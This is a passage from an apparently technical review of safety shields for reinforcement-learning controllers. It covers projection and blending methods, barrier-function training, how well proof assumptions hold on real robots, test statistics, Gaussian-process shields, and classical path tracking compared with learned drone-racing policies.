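Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement gave higher rewards than projection or masking, and the penalty improved both replacement and projection. The individual results in the table vary widely. The penalty helped PPO with random replacement and slightly hurt it with fail-safe replacement, though PPO's results varied so much between episodes that the second difference means little. Masking had the best reward of any method with TD3 (−0.16) and one of the worst with PPO (−0.43). A version of PPO that chose from a list of actions had no violations in the test even without a shield, and its reward of −0.11 equalled that of the best shielded version.

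As expected, storing the executed action instead of the proposed one raised the intervention rate from 23% to 86% for PPO with random replacement, but lowered it from 12% to 7% for TD3. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy methods.

The drone task probably favours replacement. The hover point lies well inside the safe set, so almost any safe action, even a random one, leaves the drone able to reach its goal. A random substitute would do more harm to a robot that has to squeeze past a trolley in a corridor. The pendulum results add little evidence, because almost every combination, shielded or not, reached about the same reward.

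Projection's high intervention rate has two likely causes. First, Krasowski and colleagues point out that an action on the edge of the safe set often leaves a smaller set of safe actions at the next step, so one correction leads to another. They also encountered small numerical errors that left the optimization without a solution. The second likely cause is the learning process.

### Why projection flattens the gradient

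Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(s, u), the return that follows from taking action u in state s. The algorithm improves the actor by shifting its output in the direction that increases Q.

For the robot at 0.6 m, the shield changes outputs of −0.9, 0 and +2 to −0.98. They all lead to the same next state and reward, so Q is flat from −0.98 to +2, which is three quarters of the range. If the best acceleration is −1.5 m/s² and the policy outputs +2, the gradient of Q is zero and can't move the policy toward a lower output.

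Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and analyse how it affects two ways of setting up the training. One treats the projection as part of the environment. The algorithm stays unchanged, and the critic has to discover the effect of the shield from data. The other treats the projection as the last layer of the policy, as Yun and colleagues do, so the critic evaluates only executed actions. The algorithm then computes the update with the chain rule:

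effect on the return = slope of Q at the executed action × slope of the projection × change in the output

In the corridor the projection is min(u, −0.98), whose slope is zero for every output above −0.98. The flat region has moved from the critic to the projection, so the policy still gets no gradient for those outputs.

With two or more action components, only part of the slope disappears. If the safe set has a straight edge, the update can still move the output along the edge but not towards it. More directions are lost at a corner, where two limits apply at once. In an illustration with a drone, Markgraf and colleagues updated an output 50 times using a learned critic. With the projection in the environment, the output never entered the safe set, and projecting it did not give the best safe action. The version with the projection in the policy also failed to reach the best action.

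Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two set-ups have the same optimal return. For algorithms that draw actions at random and whose critic estimates only the value of states, such as advantage actor-critic, every update is also the same in both. The set-ups differ for deterministic policies, because the projection's slope is exactly zero, whereas the critic, a neural network, fits a flat region imperfectly and its errors can leave some slope. They assume that the safe actions form a convex set, so that there is always a single closest safe action.

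The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × |output − executed action|²

At an output of +2, this penalty has a slope of 2w × 2.98, or about 6w, which pushes the output towards the safe range. A constant penalty per correction is flat except for a step at −0.98, so it helps only if exploration crosses that step. This fits the benchmark, in which a constant penalty hardly changed the intervention rate of projection for any of the three continuous algorithms, but cut the rate from 46% to 2% when PPO chose from a list of actions. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work also found that proportional penalties often beat constant ones, and tests on a real quadrotor confirmed this in 2025.

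If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not affect the critic in the same way, because the critic never evaluates a rejected output. Designers instead add a term for the size of the correction to the actor's loss. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates future penalties, which restores the correspondence between the two set-ups. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was in the policy. With a suitable remedy, that version could match or outperform the environment version with a penalty. It also requires more computation, because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimization problem at every update.

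### Blending the learned and the safe action

A shield can also take over gradually. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the machine executes a weighted average of the policy's action and a safe controller's action:

executed = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is close to 0 where there is no danger and rises towards 1 as the safety margin shrinks. A change of 1 in the policy's output changes the executed action by 1 − λ, so the slope decreases gradually instead of dropping to zero at the edge. Exploration also shrinks near danger, because the weighting multiplies the variance of the policy's random outputs by (1 − λ)².

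Cao and colleagues derive the smallest weight that keeps the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen level, assuming that the margin changes linearly between the two actions. If the corridor policy's outputs have a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the safe action is −2, and the chosen level is 5%, the weight is 0.76, which leaves the policy with about a quarter of its slope. The executed actions then have a mean of −1.06, and one in twenty exceeds the limit of −0.98.

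That still leaves a 5% risk at every step, and an average of a safe and an unsafe action is not necessarily safe. The design therefore also allows a hard check on the action, which cuts off the learning signal when it triggers, as before. Cao and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks, the method was comparable in safety to standard filters and performed the tasks as well as or better than existing safe learning methods. They also used the method to train on a real cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole.

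### Learning to lean on the shield

A policy that trains with a shield and without a penalty gets no extra reward for learning to brake by itself. In the corridor it can output +2 m/s² constantly, because the shield turns this into braking near the wall and the reward is the same as if the policy had braked. If somebody then removes the shield when the robot is at 0.6 m and moving left at 1 m/s, the robot hits the wall 0.31 s later.

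Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this effect. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a barrier filter that corrected its velocity v to the closest safe velocity v_safe. With only one constraint, the solution is a short formula, so the filter could run in 4,096 simulations at once without a numerical solver. They also added a multiple of this term to the reward:

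min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

Here v is the policy's own output. The first term penalizes the policy for violating the barrier condition, and the second adds a penalty of up to 1 that grows with the size of the correction. The second term levels off for large corrections, but the first keeps growing, so the policy always has a gradient to follow.

The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

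| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | | 91.9% |
| Neither | | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the first two policies were indistinguishable. With it off, the policy whose only safety measure during training was the filter did worse than one trained with no safety measures.

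The table also suggests that the policy learned mostly from the reward term. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without a filter from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The filter clearly helped by preventing violations during training, and it may also have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the velocity, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of tests without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone.

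Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with this method and ran it without a filter because, they said, noisy estimates of the robot's state make an online filter hard to use. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalized contact forces, so the barrier terms may not explain all of the improvement.

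No proof covers the robot in this form. The paper's theorem applies to a point whose velocity the filter corrects at every step, and it shows that h stays above a bound that approaches the usual one as the time step shrinks. It does not cover the same point without the filter, let alone a humanoid whose legs may not produce the intended velocity. The only evidence for those cases is experimental, and the point robot failed 73 of 1,000 tests without the filter. Keeping the filter would have prevented most of those failures.

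### What happens without the shield in training

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the policy never has a shield. The policy chooses a command and how long to hold it before reading the sensors again. Longer intervals reduce communication but increase risk. The shield predicts the machine's state at the end of the interval. If that state would break a limit, the shield substitutes a linear feedback law and the shortest interval, and the policy loses 100 points.

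In one ablation, the researchers trained new policies without the shield or this penalty. The table shows the average interval these policies achieved.

| Machine | With shield (s) | Without shield (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Drone in a plane | 0.281 | 0.222 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 0.302 | 0.310 |

The accumulated position error also doubled on the cart-pole and tripled on the planar drone. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the shield is essential because it lets the policy try long intervals without losing control. The results on the first three machines fit this explanation, but the ablation removed both the override and the penalty, so it cannot separate their effects.

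Another comparison comes closer to separating them by removing only the override and keeping a penalty, adjusted by the Lagrangian method, for breaking the same predicted limit. On the first three machines, the penalty alone was a poor substitute for the shield. The intervals were 21% to 52% shorter, and in the worst case the policy broke the limit 35% of the time even at its best point in training. On the three-dimensional drone, however, the Lagrangian method achieved slightly longer intervals than the shield, with no violations. That drone used SAC, while the other comparisons used deep Q-learning, so some of the shield's advantage may depend on the algorithm. Removing both the shield and the penalty still roughly doubled the three-dimensional drone's tilt.

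A second ablation kept the shield but fixed the interval, so the policy learned only the command. On the pendulum, the shield then overrode the policy with the backup controller in 81% of steps. PPO also did badly on the pendulum. It either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the shield, and its best average interval was 0.09 s, compared with 0.40 s for deep Q-learning.

The best policies rarely triggered the shield in normal conditions. On the cart-pole, it intervened in 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30% without retraining, the rate rose to 14%, so a low rate in normal conditions is not a good reason to remove the shield.

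## Judging how strong the guarantee is

Every guarantee in this field is conditional. The corridor robot stays clear of the wall if, among other things, the floor pushes it no harder than 0.5 m/s² and the position reading is right. An auditor can take the proof as correct and ask whether its conditions hold on the real machine, and whether anyone would notice if they failed. The kind of guarantee also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against using the same unqualified safety label for a proof about an abstract model, a proof for bounded disturbances, and a good record on hardware.

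### What every proof assumes

| Assumption | How it could fail in the corridor | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model and disturbance bound | The floor pushes at 1.0 m/s² | The measured next state lies outside the predicted range |
| Accurate state estimate | The position sensor reads 10 cm too low | Sensors disagree, or time stamps are old; possibly no sign |
| Computation within the time step | The solver needs 120 ms of a 100 ms step | Missed deadlines, use of the fallback |
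| Safe initial state | The shield starts with the robot at 0.9 m, moving left at 1 m/s | The first recorded margin is negative |
| Complete statement of the hazard | The rule covers the walls but not the parked trolley | None: the margin is positive when the robot crashes |

The first assumption is harder to check than it looks, because good tracking does not show that the model is right. *Physical AI* makes this point in general terms. If wear limits the corridor robot's motors to 1 m/s² instead of 2, the robot still follows its reference as well as before, because normal tracking never needs more than 0.64 m/s². But its worst-case stopping distance from 1 m/s triples to 1 m, as with the weak backup controller in the section on continuous motion. Only a braking test would reveal the fault before an emergency stop.

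Errors in the state estimate can go unnoticed because the log usually records the same estimate that the shield used. If the estimate places the robot 10 cm farther from the wall than it really is, the log of a collision shows the robot stopping 10 cm short of the wall. Engineers therefore need a measurement that the shield does not use, such as one from an overhead camera.

The shield's slowest computation step matters more than its average one. A simulator often waits for the shield to finish before it advances, so a simulated run without safety violations doesn't show whether the shield can meet its deadlines.

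A machine can also enter an unsafe state after a restart or when a person hands over control. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer then needs a separate fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the least dangerous action. The original guarantee does not apply until the machine returns to the safe set.

The last assumption concerns what the designers wrote down. Even if a shield keeps the robot out of every state that the model marks as a collision, the robot may still hit a trolley that its vision system fails to recognize. The shield's log doesn't help check this assumption, so the evidence has to come from accident reports, near misses and people who know the site.

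### A floor that pushes twice as hard

In the section on continuous motion, the shield allowed a command of −0.98 m/s² when the corridor robot was at e = 0.6 m and moving left at 1 m/s. Under the assumed disturbance, a leftward push from the floor of 0.5 m/s², this command left the robot exactly enough distance to stop. Here, the floor pushes left at 1.0 m/s² instead.

The push cancels the braking almost completely. After one step of 0.1 s, the robot is at 0.70 m and still moving at 1.002 m/s. The shield now commands full braking, but the floor leaves only 2 − 1 = 1 m/s² of deceleration, so the robot needs another

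1.002²/(2 × 1) = 0.50 m

and would stop at 1.20 m, 0.20 m past the limit. In reality it hits the wall at about 0.64 m/s. The shield computed the right answer for the wrong floor. Full braking from the beginning would not have saved the robot either, because it would have stopped at 1.10 m.

The log shows the problem after one step. The shield's margin, 1 − e − v²/3, falls from +0.067 to −0.035 m, although an approved command should never make it negative. Engineers can also compute the disturbance directly by subtracting the commanded acceleration from the measured one:

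w = (1.002 − 1)/0.1 + 0.98 = 1.0 m/s²

But if each speed reading may be off by 2 cm/s, the estimate from a single step could be wrong by 0.4 m/s². A permitted push of 0.5 m/s² could then look like 0.9, and the real push of 1.0 m/s² could look like 0.6. Averaging over half a second reduces the error to 0.08 m/s², but the robot reaches the wall after 0.47 s, so the monitor would only protect the next run.

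*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify for each monitor the assumption it checks, the signal it uses, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. In the corridor, the deadline is the difficult part, because a monitor that takes half a second to raise an alarm is useful only if the robot still has room to stop by then.

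Designing for a push of 1.0 m/s² from the start would have prevented this crash. The safe set would be e + v²/2 ≤ 1 for leftward motion, which at 0.6 m allows only 0.89 m/s. This would lower the speed limit everywhere, for instance from 1.73 to 1.41 m/s on the centre line. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) found the same trade-off in tests of reachability-based shields: a larger assumed bound improved observed safety but required more intervention. Its alternative assumes a limit on the disturbance's total effort instead of its strength at each moment, and matched the observed safety of the safest other shield with less intervention. That suits short, hard pushes, such as a wheel slipping, but a steady slope would eventually exceed any limit on total effort.

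### How much error a shield tolerates

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) measured the effect of a wrong model. Its shield keeps a vehicle in a corridor and relies on an assumed value for tyre grip. The researchers varied the true grip and the assumed grip independently from 0.52 to 1.32 and ran 30 trials for each of the 81 combinations. When the two values matched, the vehicle completed every trial. An error of about 0.10 did no harm. With a true grip of 0.92, violations occurred in 40% of trials when the assumed value was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, about 90% of trials failed.

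Assuming too little grip can therefore also be unsafe. The shield then chooses commands for a vehicle that slides more easily, and those commands can take a vehicle with better grip out of the corridor. The result also makes the intervention rate harder to use as a warning. The rate fell from 92% under the most pessimistic assumption to 60% under the most optimistic one, because an optimistic shield overestimates the vehicle's safety margin. Someone who watched only this rate would have thought the vehicle was becoming safer.

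Estimating the disturbance during the run helps, provided that the shield also allows for errors in the estimate. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) tested this on a real robot arm that had to stay on one side of a plane. With an ordinary barrier function, the arm crossed the plane. Subtracting an estimate of the disturbance helped, but the arm still crossed at times because the estimate was sometimes wrong. An added error bound, which used conformal prediction to adapt to recent errors, effectively covered the remaining error at a 90% confidence level. A fixed bound from earlier data did not adapt when the disturbance changed. A 90% level is modest for a controller that makes many decisions a second.

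### The race cars that left the track

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) tests the same computed safe sets in simulation and on hardware. The cars are about 10 cm long and drive on a track 37 cm wide. Every plan has three 0.16 s segments, each with a constant speed and turn rate. The planner considers only plans that stay in the viability kernel, the planning model's largest control-invariant set. A model predictive controller then tracks the chosen plan using a more detailed model of the car.

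Liniger and Lygeros computed the kernel on a grid of 65 million points, using the same kind of iteration that finds the winning region of a safety game. A real car is almost never exactly on a grid point, so they also computed a more cautious version in which an opponent exploits the grid error. This version took about 44 hours to compute instead of 5.

In simulated runs of 200 s (10,000 time steps), the car was never outside the track limits with the ordinary kernel and was outside them for one time step with the cautious kernel. In equally long runs on the real track, it was outside them for 42 and 46 time steps, respectively. The researchers had moved the track limits inwards by 1.5 cm for the kernel and 0.5 cm for the tracking controller, and they counted a violation when the car came within 0.5 cm of the edge. They attribute the increase on the real track mainly to the larger difference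 between the model and the real car. Missed planner deadlines probably do not explain it, because the planner's slowest step took 13 ms and the controller ran every 20 ms.

The cautious kernel protects against grid error, but on this evidence grid error did not cause the cars to leave the track. Another simulation result supports this. With a finer grid, violations rose from 0 to 3 for the ordinary kernel and from 1 to 6 for the cautious one, while lap times fell by about 0.2 s. These counts are too small to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that the finer grid removed space that had served as an unplanned safety margin against other kinds of error.

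When the real car left the kernel, the planner had no safe plan. It then treated the car as if it were in the nearest safe grid cell, or ordered an emergency stop if no neighbouring cell was safe. The tracking controller used soft constraints for the same reason. These measures are sensible, but the kernel's guarantee covers none of them. The published table lists violations and computing times but does not count these substitutions, so it doesn't show how often the car was driving outside its guarantee.

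### Safe and stuck

A robot can satisfy every rule against collisions by never moving. Worst-case models can cause this, as in the grid example with dropped commands, but a deadlock can also occur with a perfect model. Suppose the corridor robot's reference leads straight through the parked trolley. The tracking controller commands the robot to go forwards, and the shield replaces this with the closest safe action, which is to stand still. The same happens at the next step, because nothing in the shield's rule makes the robot go round the trolley.

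*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) proves that the tracking error stays within a constant multiple of the shield's largest correction, and that the drone returns to its reference if the shield stops intervening after some finite time. In the deadlock, the shield never stops intervening, so only the first result applies.

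Computing the safe set more cautiously can make the task impossible. When Liniger and Lygeros placed obstacles on their track, one layout left the cautious kernel empty, so the controller using it could not certify a lap from any state. It could not certify standing still either, because the planning model has no way to stop the car. With the ordinary kernel, the car found a way through.

A requirement to finish eventually, known as a liveness property, is not a safety rule, but adding a deadline turns it into one. If a robot must reach the far door within two minutes, the log shows a violation if it hasn't arrived by then. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can help enforce a liveness property by forbidding states from which the goal is out of reach, for example by stopping a drone from draining its battery on a detour. This is enough if the policy will eventually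 try every permitted action. Otherwise the shield has to force progress, and it may do so too early, when the policy was about to finish the task by itself.

### What to measure

The number of violations is the obvious measure, and engineers should state whether they count runs, separate incidents or time steps. Liniger and Lygeros' 42 violating time steps add up to less than a second of driving, and could come from many brief violations or a few longer ones.

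The worst margin in each run is more informative than whether the run passed. *RTAMT* (2025), a software library that generates monitors from temporal logic rules, returns a signed margin instead of pass or fail. In its example, a signal must stay at or below 1.1. One controller satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.048, and another breaks it by 0.198. A thousand collision-free runs of the corridor robot are more reassuring if the smallest distance to the limit was 20 cm than if it was 3 mm.

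The intervention rate alone is ambiguous, because a high rate can mean an unsafe policy or an overly strict shield. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) formalizes strictness by calling a shield ε-restrictive if it intervenes only when a randomly drawn sequence of later commands would keep the machine safe with probability at most ε. Engineers could apply this idea to a log by simulating each rejected action and searching for a safe continuation. If they find one for most of the rejected actions, the shield is probably too strict. A rising rate on an unchanged task is also a warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent shield activation, repeated replanning and longer task times as possible signs of shrinking margins, even when no single event is a failure.

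A complete report also includes the number of infeasible steps, in which the shield found no permitted action or no plan in time, and the share of tasks completed, which reveals deadlocks. Even with a good proof and no violations, a shield needs more work if its intervention rate is 60% and the agent completes only 20% of its tasks.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the corridor robot completes n independent runs without a violation. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

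p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that makes 100 trips a day could still have an accident about every three days. A single violation in the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to 0.47%. To show a rate below one in a million, engineers would need three million clean runs, which at 30 seconds each would take almost three years of continuous driving. In the grip study's matched settings, the 30 clean trials per combination are consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5%.

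Many impressive test counts are not counts of independent tests. A thousand time steps from one run do not count as a thousand independent tests, and a thousand runs on the same level floor provide little evidence about behavior on a sloping one. Results from testing a single trained policy also do not extend to the next policy that the same training program produces.

Tests are more useful for checking the assumptions than for counting crashes. In 1,000 clean runs, the robot collects many thousands of measurements of the floor's push. If the largest is 0.2 m/s², the assumed bound of 0.5 is well above anything measured. If it is 0.49, the number of violations is still zero, but the designers should worry that the bound is too low.

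### Shields with a learned model

When nobody knows the equations of motion, the shield can learn them from data. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions. If a tiny change of action could have a completely different effect, no amount of data about one action would say anything about its neighbours. They therefore assume that the dynamics change at a limited rate, that a first policy is safe in some small region, and that the statistical model is well calibrated. With f for the true next state, μ for the prediction and σ for the model's stated uncertainty, calibration means that

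|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u)

holds for some constant β, for all states x and actions u at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The model may be wrong, but it has to know how wrong it could be.

Suppose a learned model of the corridor robot predicts that it will stop at 0.88 m, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The limit is six standard deviations away, so the risk of crossing it is about one in a billion. If the true standard deviation is 0.04 m, the limit is three standard deviations away and the risk is about one in 740. Engineers can test the model's calibration by counting how often the measured next state falls outside its 95% interval. If this happens in 15% of steps, the model is overconfident. This test covers only states the robot has visited, but the guarantee assumes that the model is calibrated in every state.

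In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) built a shield on a Gaussian process model of the system's dynamics. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value and an uncertainty, which grows where data are scarce. Their shield works like model predictive shielding with a linear backup controller, except that it predicts a region of possible states at each step instead of a single state, and the whole region has to pass the test.

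They compared it with Bastani's model predictive shielding (MPS), its dynamic extension (DMPS), and two methods that only limit the expected cost: PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each update so that the policy should stay within its cost budget. The table gives the average return over five training runs for six of the ten tasks, with the percentage of safe episodes at the end of training in brackets. This percentage was always 100% for the three shields.

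| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Cart-pole, moving the cart | 31 | 43 | 65 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Car in a valley | 91 | 85 | 81 | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Point robot, one obstacle in the way | 23 | −2 | 20 | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
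| One-legged hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The second row shows how much a shield can reduce reward. CPO's reward was almost five times that of the Gaussian-process shield, with violations in 2% of episodes. That rate might be acceptable for a limit on comfort or wear, but if each violation were a collision, 100 trips a day would mean about two collisions a day. The zeros for PPO-Lagrangian mainly show that training failed to meet its own constraint, because its cost budget was 0.01 and a policy that breaks the limit in every episode is far over that.

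Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is unfair in both directions. Their shield starts with a backup controller and an invariant set, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do not have. The researchers gave the two predictive shields the exact equations of motion and removed disturbances and sensor noise for them. Among the shields, differences in return are often smaller than the uncertainty. In the obstacle task, for example, the standard errors are 6 for the Gaussian-process shield and 14 for DMPS.

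The 100% figure applies only after the model has become well calibrated. Violations occurred early in training, before it was. The algorithm also starts with data from random actions, which would need separate protection on a real machine. Five training runs without a failure don't rule out, at 95% confidence, a method that fails in up to 45% of runs.

The paper also gives a theoretical bound of 98% for the cart-pole, which is 1 minus 200 steps with a risk of 0.01% each. (The text sometimes gives the risk per step as 0.001%, but the published bounds match 0.01%.) The proof seems to underestimate the risk. It requires each predicted region to contain the state with 99.99% probability, but a recovery succeeds only if the state stays within the limits at every step. Adding up the risks over the default horizon of 20 steps gives 0.2% per decision, which lowers the bound for the whole episode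 to 60%. The proof also assumes that the predicted distributions are normal. In the researchers' own tests for one obstacle task, 13 of 21 time steps failed a check of this assumption. With 5,000 samples, such a check detects even harmless deviations, but a 99.99% guarantee depends on the extreme tail, where small deviations matter most.

Whether the method can run in real time is also an open question. In the paper's runtime comparison, choosing an action for the cart-pole with a 20-step horizon took 1.65 s, far too long to balance a real pole. Checking by random simulation would be even slower, because the formula for a clean test record requires about 46,000 simulated recoveries per decision to show with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.01%.

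The hopper scored 1,000 by staying upright for a full 1,000-step episode without getting anywhere. The task pays one point per step for staying upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. The invariant set was so small that almost every state counted as unrecoverable, so the shield intervened at every step and kept the robot from making progress. The set came from sampling, with 256 simulated runs for each candidate size. Even if all 256 runs succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 1.2%, but the theorem assumes the set is invariant.

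## Comparison with classical planned-path tracking

In the classical approach, a planner computes a reference trajectory and a hand-designed controller follows it, without any learning. The tube calculations then apply directly, and there is no neural network to shield. A learned policy is worth the added complexity only if it performs better. Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly in racing, where lap times are easy to compare and small errors cause crashes.

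### Three ways to follow a reference

The geometric controller from the section on planning runs two feedback loops, one inside the other. The outer loop compares the drone's position p and velocity v with the reference values p_d and v_d and computes a desired acceleration:

a = −K_p(p − p_d) − K_v(v − v_d) + a_d

plus a constant term that cancels gravity. K_p and K_v are gains, and a_d is the planned acceleration. The inner loop uses the same kind of feedback to tilt the drone so that its thrust produces the desired acceleration.

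Engineers call the term a_d feedforward. It supplies the acceleration that the plan requires without waiting for an error to appear. Suppose the corridor robot's reference weaves 0.5 m to either side of the centre line at 1.5 rad/s, or about once every four seconds. The planned acceleration peaks at 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.13 m/s². If the feedback law from the planning section ignores it, the deviation d obeys

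d″ + 4d′ + 4d = w − a_d

and the plan's own acceleration acts like a disturbance. Even on a level floor, the robot strays up to 1.13/(4 + 1.5²) = 0.18 m from its reference. With feedforward a_d cancels, and the 0.125 m tube holds again.

Predictive tracking uses MPC to follow the reference. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, use the cost

|x − x_ref|² + |u − u_ref|²

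summed over the planning horizon, with weights for each component of the state x and the input u. The optimization includes the motors' limits, and because it looks ahead, the machine can start a turn early.

Contouring control needs only a path and chooses its own timing. The cost is

|e|² + |ω|², summed over the horizon, − ρθ

where e is the distance from the path, ω the rate at which the drone turns, and θ the distance along the path that it will have covered by the end of the horizon. The constant ρ sets the value of progress. Suppose a person makes the corridor robot wait for two seconds while its reference moves on at 2 m/s. Under predictive tracking the robot's target is now 4 m ahead, so the robot races to catch up. Under contouring control it simply continues from where it stopped.

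Finding the nearest point on a path is itself an optimization problem, so the usual formulation adds progress along the path as a variable. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) splits the distance between the vehicle and the corresponding path point into a contouring error, perpendicular to the path, and a lag error along it. Penalizing the lag error keeps the progress variable close to the true progress.

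The weights need care, as a bend in the corridor shows. Let the centre line have a radius of 4 m, and let the robot drive at 2 m/s and cut the corner by a distance d. It then advances along the centre line at 8/(4 − d) m/s. If each metre of progress earns ρ points and the offset costs d² points per second, the best d maximizes

8ρ/(4 − d) − d²

The robot cuts the corner by 0.29 m with ρ = 1 and by 0.77 m with ρ = 2. With ρ = 2.25 it reaches the wall, because the cost function has no term for the wall.

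### Which of them come with proofs

Kunapuli and colleagues state that geometric control converges to the reference with no steady-state error. Proofs of this assume an exact model and motors that can always deliver the commanded thrust. If a drone weighs 10% more than its model, the controller has to command an extra 0.98 m/s² of upward acceleration to hover, and the feedback supplies this only when the drone is below its reference. With a gain of K_p = 4, it hovers 0.98/4, or about 0.25 m, too low. Convergence also doesn't rule out overshooting into a wall on the way to the reference, so a safety case also needs a tube that bounds the tracking error throughout the flight.

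Predictive tracking can guarantee that limits hold at every step if the designer adds the tightened limits and terminal set of tube MPC and the disturbance stays within its bound. A plain predictive controller has no such guarantee. For a racing drone, the optimization is also nonconvex, and Song and colleagues point out that this complicates both the stability theory and the numerical solution. The same applies to contouring control.

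### The case for learning the whole task

Song and colleagues compared predictive tracking and contouring control with an RL policy on a drone racing track with seven gates. The policy has no reference at all. With g for the centre of the next gate, its reward at each step is

|g − p_before| − |g − p_now| − 0.01|ω|

The drone loses 10 points for crashing and gains 10 for finishing. Between two gates, the progress terms add up to the drone's initial distance from the centre of the next gate minus its distance when it passes that gate. A drone that passes 0.3 m from the centre therefore loses 0.3 points, which favours a safe line. Flying faster increases the return because the drone passes more gates before the episode ends and because discounting makes early points worth more.

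The researchers designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone. They tested the controllers in a simulator based on that model, in a second simulator with detailed aerodynamics, and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions and a delay of 40 ms, and the tests in the simple simulator also varied thrust and drag. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

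| Test | Predictive tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
| Realistic simulator | no success | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Real drone | no success | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

Predictive tracking was fastest when it worked, but on the real drone it crashed immediately after launch. Its reference was a minimum-time trajectory, which, like the corridor robot's 1.26 s manoeuvre, left no margin for corrections. Song and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had flown the same kind of controller with a plan that kept some thrust in reserve. That controller completed every flight, but took 6.12 s per lap. It is therefore the fairest comparison for the learned policy on the real drone, taking 14% longer than the policy's 5.35 s but avoiding the crashes the policy sometimes has.

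Song and colleagues tested whether RL did better because of its optimizer or its objective. They first trained a policy on the same tracking cost that the predictive controller minimizes. The policy had a higher tracking cost than the controller in both simulators, so RL was worse at optimizing this objective. Both completed a lap in about 4.9 s in the simple simulator and failed in the realistic one. The researchers then used the same RL algorithm to train one policy on the tracking cost and another on gate progress, without varying the drone's parameters during training. In the realistic simulator, the gate-progress policy passed every gate and the tracking policy failed. They conclude that RL's advantage came from a better objective rather than better optimization.

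The experiment is well designed, and its first half is convincing. The second half shows that tracking a minimum-time trajectory is a poor objective when the model is wrong. The researchers did not repeat this test with a reference that left some thrust in reserve, so the result can't be assumed to hold for every reference.

A policy that isn't tied to a timed reference can adapt when the drone changes. In another test, the researchers flew a more powerful drone at up to 108 km/h for 15 laps without a crash. An old battery reduced the available thrust during one of the five flights. The policy flew slower laps and finished, whereas a timed reference would have kept requiring thrust the motors could no longer deliver. The policy also beat the lap times of three professional pilots, aided by a motion-capture system that supplied near-perfect position measurements.

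### A tunnel around the path

A contouring controller from 2024 suggests that a better objective does not require RL. The drone can take any line inside a tunnel that surrounds the path and narrows at each gate. The penalty for leaving the centre of the path can be low because the tunnel keeps the drone away from the gate frames. In the bend above, a tunnel with a half-width of 0.875 m would stop the robot from reaching the wall even with ρ = 2.25.

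Every plan must also end on a closed loop through the gate centres, which the drone can repeat indefinitely. This loop is a terminal set, so the usual proof of recursive feasibility applies.

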